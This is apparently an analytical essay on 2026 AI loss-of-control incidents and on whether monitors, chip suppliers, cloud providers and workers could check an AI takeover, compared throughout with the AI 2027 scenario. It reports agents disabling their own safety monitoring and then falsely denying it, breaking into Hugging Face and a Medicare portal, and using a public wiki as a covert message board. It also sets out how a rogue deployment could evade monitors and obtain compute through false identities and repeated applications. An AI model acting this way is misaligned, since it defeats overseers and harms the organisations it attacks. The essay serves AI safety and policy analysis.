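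The earliest warning was probably the most valuable. The research model that did most of the damage in July had trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the model's habit of probing its surroundings had grown during the run because probing sometimes earned a reward. Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the model would still have had the same habits. Acting on the sighting in May could have kept some of those habits from forming.

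In *AI 2027*, the warning reaches the top of the company and the committee overrules it. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI asked a senior leader to stop the test and was refused. The warnings reached only people much lower down, who had no clear instruction to escalate them. The incident is therefore poor evidence that real leaders would vote as the fictional committee does, but it is good evidence that a company can miss serious warnings without anyone at the top making a reckless decision. This failure is also easier to fix, and OpenAI is now writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to pause or end a run.

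### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

Warnings can also fail to reach anyone outside the company. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay could have come from slow discovery, which better monitoring would shorten, or from slow disclosure, which depends on whether companies have to report incidents.

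A different problem appeared in October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Both cases are closer to the fiction than the events of July were. An operator who sees no alarm and gets a reassuring answer from the agent has little reason to look further. Agent-4 keeps its position at OpenBrain in much the same way, with the difference that OpenAI found out.

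### Why sensible people dismiss alarms

Because dangerous behaviour is rare, most alarms from even a good monitor are false. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day and 10 of those runs are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about more than 99 per cent of them.

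Reading all the day's alarms at fifteen minutes each would take about 250 hours, or more than thirty people working eight-hour shifts. Catching every harmful run instead of 90 per cent would hardly help, since it would add only one true alarm. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless runs would help a great deal, because nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. A second monitor could also cut false alarms by checking whatever the first one flagged, provided the two did not make the same mistakes.

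The answer also depends heavily on how common the harm is. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. If each case was a single run, the imaginary monitor would have produced about 500 alarms for every real one. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cybersecurity tests. In that test, nearly nine in ten of the same monitor's alarms would have been real. Ignoring alarms could be sensible in the first setting but foolish in the second, and an on-call engineer may not know which one they are in.

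Hospitals have long had a problem with alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that turned out not to matter. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85 to 99 per cent of the alarms from monitoring equipment needed no clinical action. It had received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents over three and a half years. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If OpenAI's staff behaved that way with the monitor in the illustration, they would investigate fewer than one alarm in a hundred.

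People can also trust a quiet alarm too much. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid in place of one's own checks. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it, because those students were watching the instruments. If a company installs a better monitor, its staff may watch less closely, which is a serious problem in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the AI gains control of the monitor.

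None of this research fits the evening of 27 June especially well. The responders investigated the alarm, found strange behaviour and decided that it was acceptable, rather than ignoring the alarm or waiting for a machine to tell them what it meant. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and its contractor saw damage to the space shuttle's rocket seals on several flights, and each safe landing made the damage look more normal. Staff who have watched agents try odd tricks for weeks without harm may likewise come to see them as normal.

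Rules such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving its most serious alarms can take some of this judgement away from a tired person working at a weekend. But no company could apply that limit to 1,000 alarms a day, so it works only while the most serious alarms are rare. That gives a busy team a motive to classify alarms as less serious. A severity scale set by an outside organisation would be harder to manipulate. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, has one for loss of control, and in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* it placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Security Institute incidents at Level 2.

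### Failures that somebody caught

People also noticed problems several times in 2026. When the agents brought down the server on 4 July, responders discovered the takeover and took the server offline within about a day. When the alarm of 19 July led them to the test, they ended it the same day, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. In September, human reviewers knew about a much smaller breach within 20 minutes, as the previous section described.

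Hugging Face detected the attack while OpenAI was unaware of it. It used an AI system that sorts through security data to separate real signals from what the company calls "the daily noise". The system detected the attack by linking several signals, not from a single alarm. This suggests that alarms can be informative together even when most of them are false. If 700 of the 100,000 runs in the illustration were harmful, instead of 10, the monitor would raise about 1,600 alarms that day. Each one would still be more likely false than true, but anyone looking at the daily total would see it rise by 60 per cent.

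Hugging Face's investigators then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Other people found incidents that OpenAI had not made public. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, turning it into another message board. A week later, OpenAI confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service. These discoveries were useful to investigators and lawmakers, but they came months after the events, too late to stop them.

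The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the AI Security Institute, tries to count such cases. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the figure for June, and more than 1,600 in the year to late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Most of them caused no significant harm. The observatory relies on posts on the social network X by users, mostly software developers, who have noticed AI systems misbehaving. As Eastern Eye (2026) explained, an incident enters the database only if somebody notices it, recognises its importance and reports it publicly. The total is therefore probably too low. The rise in July is also hard to interpret, since the news about Hugging Face may have prompted people to report incidents they would previously have ignored.

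Most of these failures came to light because the agents did something conspicuous, such as crashing a server, breaking into a company that was watching, or leaving thousands of edits on a public website. They made little effort to hide from people. Agent-4 and Sable are much more careful. After the vote, Agent-4 acts more cautiously to avoid proving its critics right, and Sable holds back a proof that would have attracted attention. The failures caught in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that operators would notice a competent and patient AI.

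They are better evidence about the period before an AI becomes that competent. Hundreds of agents that work together need to communicate, and OpenAI's agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. A more capable group might write less or disguise its messages better, but less capable groups would probably have come before it, and people could find their clumsier attempts. OpenAI's staff had found one such attempt by the end of May.

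## Chip makers, power companies and data centres that accept the order

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on processors that other companies had designed, made and supplied with power. An AI trying to take over would need such companies too, but most scenarios barely mention them.

### What somebody has to sell

*AI 2027* gives the most detail on these suppliers. In 2026 OpenBrain needs 6 gigawatts of power at peak, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors, and AI worldwide needs 38 gigawatts. In August 2027 more than 80 per cent of American AI chips still come from TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that makes chips designed by other companies. The story treats TSMC mainly as a military target. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, but nobody asks whether TSMC might turn down an order.

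The real industry depends on TSMC as well. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra says that AI companies are already straining TSMC and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Some AI companies, such as Google, design their own chips but still need TSMC to make them.

TSMC is therefore a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one refusal stops the purchase. But in *AI 2027* the refusal would have to come early. OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. A chip ordered in March would probably reach a working data centre in the autumn, so the AIs do most of the dangerous research on machines the company already owns. To withhold those machines, suppliers would have had to refuse in 2025 or 2026, when OpenBrain's models were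 unreliable assistants and nobody had evidence against them. *AI 2027* also considers a takeoff five times slower plausible. At that speed, the nine months from March to December would become almost four years, and a refusal after the first warning signs could make a large difference.

### Whose name is on the order

In Cotra's takeover path, the orders for more computing power come from a compromised but genuine AI company with real staff and a good payment record. The AI may only have recommended a bigger data centre, much as Agent-3 in *AI 2027* suggests how OpenBrain should allocate its resources. A chip maker or power company could check everything about this customer and find no reason to refuse.

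The AI company has a better chance than its suppliers of noticing a rogue deployment, because it can check its machines against the list of jobs they are supposed to be running. A rogue deployment needs processor time, so the machines should be busier than the listed jobs can explain. This check fails if the agents have also tampered with the list. An outside supplier would need a general rule to act on, such as a law that stops deliveries to any AI company that hasn't passed a safety review.

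A rogue deployment outside its developer has more difficulty getting computing power, because it needs money and a false identity that the supplier could detect. Buying chips also requires a delivery address, a building and electricity, all of which involve more people. Renting them from a cloud provider may require only an account, so renting is more likely. The AI could also break into other people's servers, which requires no supplier's consent, though the owners may notice that their machines have slowed down.

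### From a design to a working rack

A company that wants new AI hardware depends on a long chain of firms. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, and a chip factory, or fab, etches it onto silicon wafers. The lithography machines for the finest patterns come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Other firms make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a packaging plant joins the two. Server makers build these parts into racks, which need a data centre and a lot of electricity.

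The table gives rough times for each stage. The fabrication and packaging times come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), and those for buildings and power lines come from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

| Stage | Who could refuse | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others; Huawei in China | Years for a new chip, none for an existing one |
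| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | 14 to 20 weeks |
| Fast memory | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Months, alongside fabrication |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and a few contractors | About 6 weeks |
| Server assembly | Many electronics firms | Weeks |
| Data-centre building | Landowners, planning authorities, builders | 2 to 3 years |
| Power connection | Power company, grid operator, regulator | 4 to 8 years if it needs a new transmission line |

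These times cover only the work itself, and customers may wait much longer for their turn because grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment are all scarce. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would more than double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. It also warned that grid strain could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

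More factories would shorten the queue for chips, but slowly. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The next section discusses whether chip factories could run without human workers.

Many people in this chain can therefore refuse an order, and they often do so because they have run out of capacity. They serve the customers who pay most and commit earliest, so a wealthy AI company does well under this system, whoever is advising it. Shortages would slow an AI's plans along with everyone else's, giving people more time to notice a problem, although no one in the queue is looking for one.

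Customers can also get around some of these refusals. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 processors in 122 days. It ran portable gas turbines on the site because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. A power company's refusal is therefore less of an obstacle than the table suggests, at least for a customer who can afford turbines, but nobody has found a comparable substitute for TSMC.

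### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei since 2020, but Huawei got them through another customer. A letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) says Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of dies (chips before packaging) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 for its Ascend AI processors. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

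The trade came to light in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. A banned buyer had needed only one plausible intermediary to get chips from the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. The discovery also depended on Huawei selling the finished product, so an AI that kept its processors in its own data centre would not be exposed this way.

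CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how the case showed that Chinese firms could use chip factories to get around restrictions. In January 2025 the American government responded with a rule that requires factories to presume an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless its designer is on an approved list or other evidence shows otherwise. Four months later, officials announced that they would not enforce a related rule on AI exports, which left some doubt about whether the factory rule still applied. The House Select Committee on China was still asking for clarification in August 2026, though it believed many firms were already complying.

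In November 2026, the government tightened the rule so that fabs could no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese chip designers, which threatened supplies for smartphones, televisions and cars. So suppliers do refuse orders when the law makes accepting them risky. These refusals mostly hurt innocent customers, who will press for exceptions, and another company like Sophgo could exploit any exception granted.

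Penalties for filling prohibited orders have been uneven. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips, but the United States does not appear to have fined it. The German company Bosch paid a penalty of half the value of the controlled goods and software it sold to Huawei, according to Morales (2026) in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. If the authorities caught one such seller in five, the expected fine would be only a tenth of the revenue, which a profitable supplier could easily absorb.

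### The Nvidia inquiry

TSMC sold to the wrong customer, while Nvidia's problem is that its chips change hands after the sale. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

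Senators are still asking about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has demanded that Nvidia preserve all related records. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that senators had also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to be used if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

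If Nvidia did comply, its case is more worrying for anyone who hopes suppliers will stop a rogue AI, because it would mean that a seller can follow the rules and still lose track of its products. *AI 2027* assumes something similar, with smuggled chips helping China to keep about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026.

But smuggling takes a lot of people. Someone has to set up the companies, sign for the crates, alter the paperwork and find a building with enough power. Chinese buyers can use businesses and contacts they already have. An AI on its own would have to recruit all of these people, and any of them could expose the scheme. The smuggling cases show that export checks can be evaded, but they are weaker evidence that an AI without human partners could evade them.

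### What a cloud provider must know about its customers

A buyer who can't get chips may still be able to use them remotely. In an opening statement included in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

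According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. In American export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a provider can't protect itself by choosing not to check.

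The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Computing in linked data centres is added together, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large customer across several sites.

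In practice, a provider has to find out who ultimately owns its customer and how much computing the customer uses, but not what the customer is running. A rogue deployment that posed as a small Canadian software company would fall outside this licence requirement, even if it rented far more than 760 processors. A broader rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that train large models. That would be closer to what is needed here, though an AI posing as an American company would still escape it.

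Governments also change their rules on which customers suppliers must refuse. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US policy on exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Ten months later the United States tightened its rules on remote access. Suppliers that refuse orders only because export law requires it will stop refusing when that requirement is lifted.

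### One seller or twenty

The number of sellers matters as much as how careful each one is. Suppose an AI approaches k sellers, and each independently accepts its order with probability a. They all refuse with probability (1−a)^k, so the chance that at least one accepts is 1−(1−a)^k. If each seller refuses nine such orders in ten (a = 0.1), the AI's chance of finding one that accepts is 10 per cent with one seller, 27 per cent with three and 88 per cent with twenty. With twenty sellers, the chance stays at 10 per cent only if each accepts about one such order in 190.

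Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes most of them, so one careful chip maker can make a big difference. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers of rented computing, but dozens of smaller companies also rent out AI processors, and some online marketplaces let private owners rent out spare machines. With so many providers, the outcome depends largely on the least careful one.

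The k in the formula counts attempts, so an AI that applies to one cloud provider under twenty different names also has an 88 per cent chance of being accepted at least once, if the provider judges each application independently. Opening an account takes minutes, so it is easy to try again. TSMC's customers need a finished chip design and months of work with its engineers, which makes twenty attempts far less practical.

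Sellers can improve their odds of stopping an AI by making their decisions less independently. If twenty providers shared a list of the customers they had refused, an AI turned away by one would be less likely to succeed with the next, and in the extreme case they would act as a single seller. But if they all relied on the same identity check, an AI that learned to beat it could get past all of them. For a trusted company's order, a is close to 1, so the number of sellers hardly matters.

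Renting from many sellers also suits running an existing model better than training a new one. Copies of a model can easily be spread across many sites, but training normally needs a huge number of processors working closely together. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. A rogue deployment on rented machines could therefore survive, and perhaps earn money, but would struggle to train a more capable successor. It would probably need to go back to a large AI company to do that, which may be why Cotra's path starts inside one.

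### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments use the chip supply to keep control. *AI 2040* presents this course, called Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by jointly regulating AI. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on the blog of Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, explains how the agreement would work.

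The two governments would first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they did. They would then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of all existing chips. Finally, the governments would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could see what the other was running. Both would raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

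Plan A would leave a rogue deployment outside its developer without most of the sellers counted above, since very few chips would be left for anyone else to rent out. It also addresses the harder problem of a trusted company under AI influence. An ordinary supplier has no reason to question such a company's order, but a foreign inspector who suspects cheating would want to know what the machines are doing.

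However, the inspectors would rely on AI systems for much of the monitoring. A secret deal between the two sides' AI monitors, like the one between the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*, would defeat both governments. Plan A's main protection against this is to stop AI development well short of superintelligence until researchers know how to make AI trustworthy.

Critics doubt that the agreement would work even between humans. Alexander describes it as "trustless", meaning that each side could rely on it even if it expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that each government would still have to trust the first declaration of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet and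 some core work has not started or is behind schedule. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. That is longer than the period from automated coding to superintelligence in *AI 2027*, so governments would have to start work on it before they were frightened.

Smuggling makes chips hard to trace through sales records, which would have listed the Huawei dies under Sophgo's name. Nvidia's chief executive calls the company's supply chain very complicated. Inspectors with access to buildings and electricity bills should do better than anyone working from invoices. A large hidden site would also be hard to power unnoticed, but the estimate of 98.5 per cent leaves little room for error.

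Alexander takes the missing 1.5 per cent seriously. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid that share of its chips and used them to train a military AI. Running an AI takes much less computing than training one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 per cent of its computing, and China has about half as much computing as OpenBrain. By those figures, 1.5 per cent of China's chips could run about 30,000 copies. That would be more than enough for a rogue deployment, though the same chips would be poorly suited to building superintelligence.

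Other critics object to the aim itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. Plan A assumes that China would accept limits because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, America has less to gain because it is ahead, but Plan A stipulates that America makes wise choices.

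Some people also fear that controlling chips would mean watching everyone's computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, so governments could leave ordinary devices alone. This argument is convincing for now, but it depends on how much computing a dangerous AI needs. Alexander expects that amount to fall as chips and algorithms improve, until academic-grade hardware is enough and no agreement of this kind could hold.

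*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement meant to slow that decline. The agreement also relies on an American and Chinese coalition that tracks chips, but it would cap the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The research ban would be much harder to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may fit in an email.

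Either agreement would also have to last for years. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed in the mid-2030s, both participating countries would have large stocks of chips, AIs as capable as the best human experts, and a reason to race again.

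## Workers who build the factories and keep the machines running

A data centre keeps working only if someone replaces failed parts, repairs the power lines and mines the materials for new machines. People still do nearly all of this. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so in most scenarios where humanity dies, the AI first gains some way to manage without human workers.

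### Why extinction has to wait

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026), an essay in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines its title term as a population of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support it, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. According to the essay, robots would have to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them, and repair whatever broke. Today's systems clearly can't do this.

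An AI that only wanted to rule people would need less automation than one that had to survive without them. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose their influence whether or not the machines could survive without them.

An AI that killed everyone might not need a complete economy right away. Solar panels and processors can last for decades, and robots could salvage more of both from empty cities. The AI would need its own power supply from the start, because the grid would fail within days or weeks without staff, but it might then spend many years learning to make chips. Instead of an automated economy, it might need only a modest number of robots that can repair one another, but nobody has built those either. The molecular machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 story are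 meant to avoid the need for robots.

In Cotra's account, people would build most of a self-sufficient AI for ordinary commercial reasons. As soon as AI could handle a stage of its own production, the companies involved would race to automate that stage because doing so would be faster and cheaper. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that lagged. This could happen without any AI scheming. But an AI that could run a power station still depends on people if they are the ones running it. A country could therefore keep its AI dependent by paying people to keep doing some essential job, if it was willing to bear the cost after its competitors had stopped.

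### Inside the special economic zones

The AIs in *AI 2027* wait to kill people until robots have filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean. The story models the build-up on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Existing factories first switch to making robots that superintelligent AI has designed. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots, and the cycle continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one. By then the robot economy has also made the mining equipment and solar panels it needs to supply itself.

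People have to cooperate at every stage before that. The table lists the 2028 steps discussed earlier and those of the following two years.

| What happens | Who has to cooperate | Stated or silent |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China set up the zones and waive the rules | Officials, legislators, courts | Stated, except for the courts |
| Trillions of dollars arrive | Wall Street investors | Stated |
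| Existing factories switch to robots | Owners, managers, engineers | Switch stated, owners' consent silent |
| Workers build the new sites | Displaced employees | Stated, with the pay that attracts them |
| Metals, parts and power arrive | Mines, component makers, power companies, hauliers | Silent, apart from a remark that the zones trade with the human economy |
| Most of the output goes into more factories | Anyone who might object or inspect | Silent |
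| New zones open around the world in 2029 | Other governments | Stated, and "not a hard sell" because early investors are now trillionaires |
| The robot economy spreads into human areas in 2030 | Governments, landowners | Permission stated, landowners silent |

The labour is the most believable of these steps. In September 2025, Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the AI could coach even people who know nothing about construction, watching through their phones as they fitted each part and making each worker a kind of "moist robot".

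These workers would have little reason to refuse well-paid work that the government has approved, especially as no single task looks dangerous. American car workers built bombers and tanks in the 1940s knowing what they were for. The coaching also weakens the bargaining position of anyone who does refuse. A strike by electricians hurts an employer because electricians are hard to replace, but an employer who can coach almost anyone to do passable electrical work will hire somebody else.

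The workforce may also be fairly small. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Staffing them at the level planned for one American robot factory would take nearly 800,000 people, still only about one in 200 American workers. These estimates don't include the people who make the parts, who may be harder to replace.

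The timetable in *AI 2027* is harder to believe than its assumptions about labour. The scenario introduces special economic zones in mid-2028 and has them making a million robots a month by the end of the year. Denain and Rivière found that Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles, and that Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to making its first trial cars. The zones would have to work faster than both companies and then reach full production almost immediately.

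Parts could cause more delay than buildings. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough of the scarcest kinds for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else uses them. Building a million humanoids a month would take 24 times as many of these reducers.

If a demand shock came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, production reaches 12 million robots a year two years earlier. However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run everything, and they leave out robots that build robots. The robots in *AI 2027* also need not be humanoid. In 2025 the world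 made about 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners, so making a million robots a month would be astonishing only if the robots could do what workers do.

### Ten years or fifty

In the debate mentioned earlier, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could manage without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January 2026 that it might come within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it within twenty years. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never comes.

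Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would still need as robots take over more of the work. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and thinks that millions of robots might one day reduce that to a few thousand. Lee doubts this because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered across the world, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under floors to connect cables and fixing a machine at a particular mine in Chile. A robot might do 99 per cent of each job and still need a person nearby for the rest.

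How many workers an AI needs matters a great deal for takeover. An AI that needs tens of millions of people in dozens of countries has to keep a whole society working, including wages, food and hospitals. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

Lee accepts that an AI could, in principle, run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But Lee thinks people wouldn't put up with this. Lee is probably right about people who know that an AI has taken over, but the workers in *AI 2027* think they have a well-paid job, and some real warehouse workers already take instructions from a headset all day.

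Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots are limited more by their hardware or by how well they are controlled. Lee stresses that dancing is easy for a robot compared with matching the human hand, which has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that control is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful in factories without a new kind of hand. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after somebody had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

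Lee's second objection, about repair, seems stronger. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however clever it is. Lee's example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots still haven't spread everywhere, though six years ago they seemed ready to and needed no obvious breakthrough. Lee suspects that maintenance, reliability and thin profits held them back.

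Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from the first robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra asked whether forecasters could assume that production would double steadily once everyone agreed the robots were good enough, as they do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing follows a predictable curve after it takes off, but thinks nobody can predict how long it will take to make the robots reliable. Waymo's cars handled 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and the rest took far longer than people expected.

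Lee's last point is about tacit knowledge, the skills people have but haven't written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, because a shortage of trained staff limits how many chip factories they can open. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

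Neither answer is complete. Companies have a strong motive to automate the work of TSMC's technicians but a weaker one to automate work at obscure suppliers further up the supply chain, and Cotra relies on general-purpose robots to do that work. Trial and error in a chip factory is also slow, since a wafer takes months to finish. That delay matters less in *AI 2027*, where people are still alive and paid to teach the AIs for two years.

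### What humanoid robots can do in 2026

Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign of having been too sceptical. The number is rising rapidly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The research firm IDC counted almost 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

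A rate of 16,000 a quarter is about 5,300 a month, so production would have to grow nearly 190-fold, or about seven and a half doublings, to reach a million a month. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, the industry would get there around the middle of 2030. At one doubling a year, it would take until 2034. Professional forecasters expect slower growth. IDC (2026) predicts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by Omdia, another research firm, of more than a million a year by the early 2030s. *AI 2027* reaches a million a month, but it assumes that a superintelligence runs the factories, which Omdia presumably does not.

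Few of these robots do the kind of work the zones would need. Counterpoint found that 13 per cent of the shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics. Most of the others are used for performances, guiding visitors, research or collecting data to train later robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, most of which were fixed machines built for one purpose. These figures fit Lee's view that companies will usually prefer a simple robot with a person beside it to a robot that imitates the whole person.

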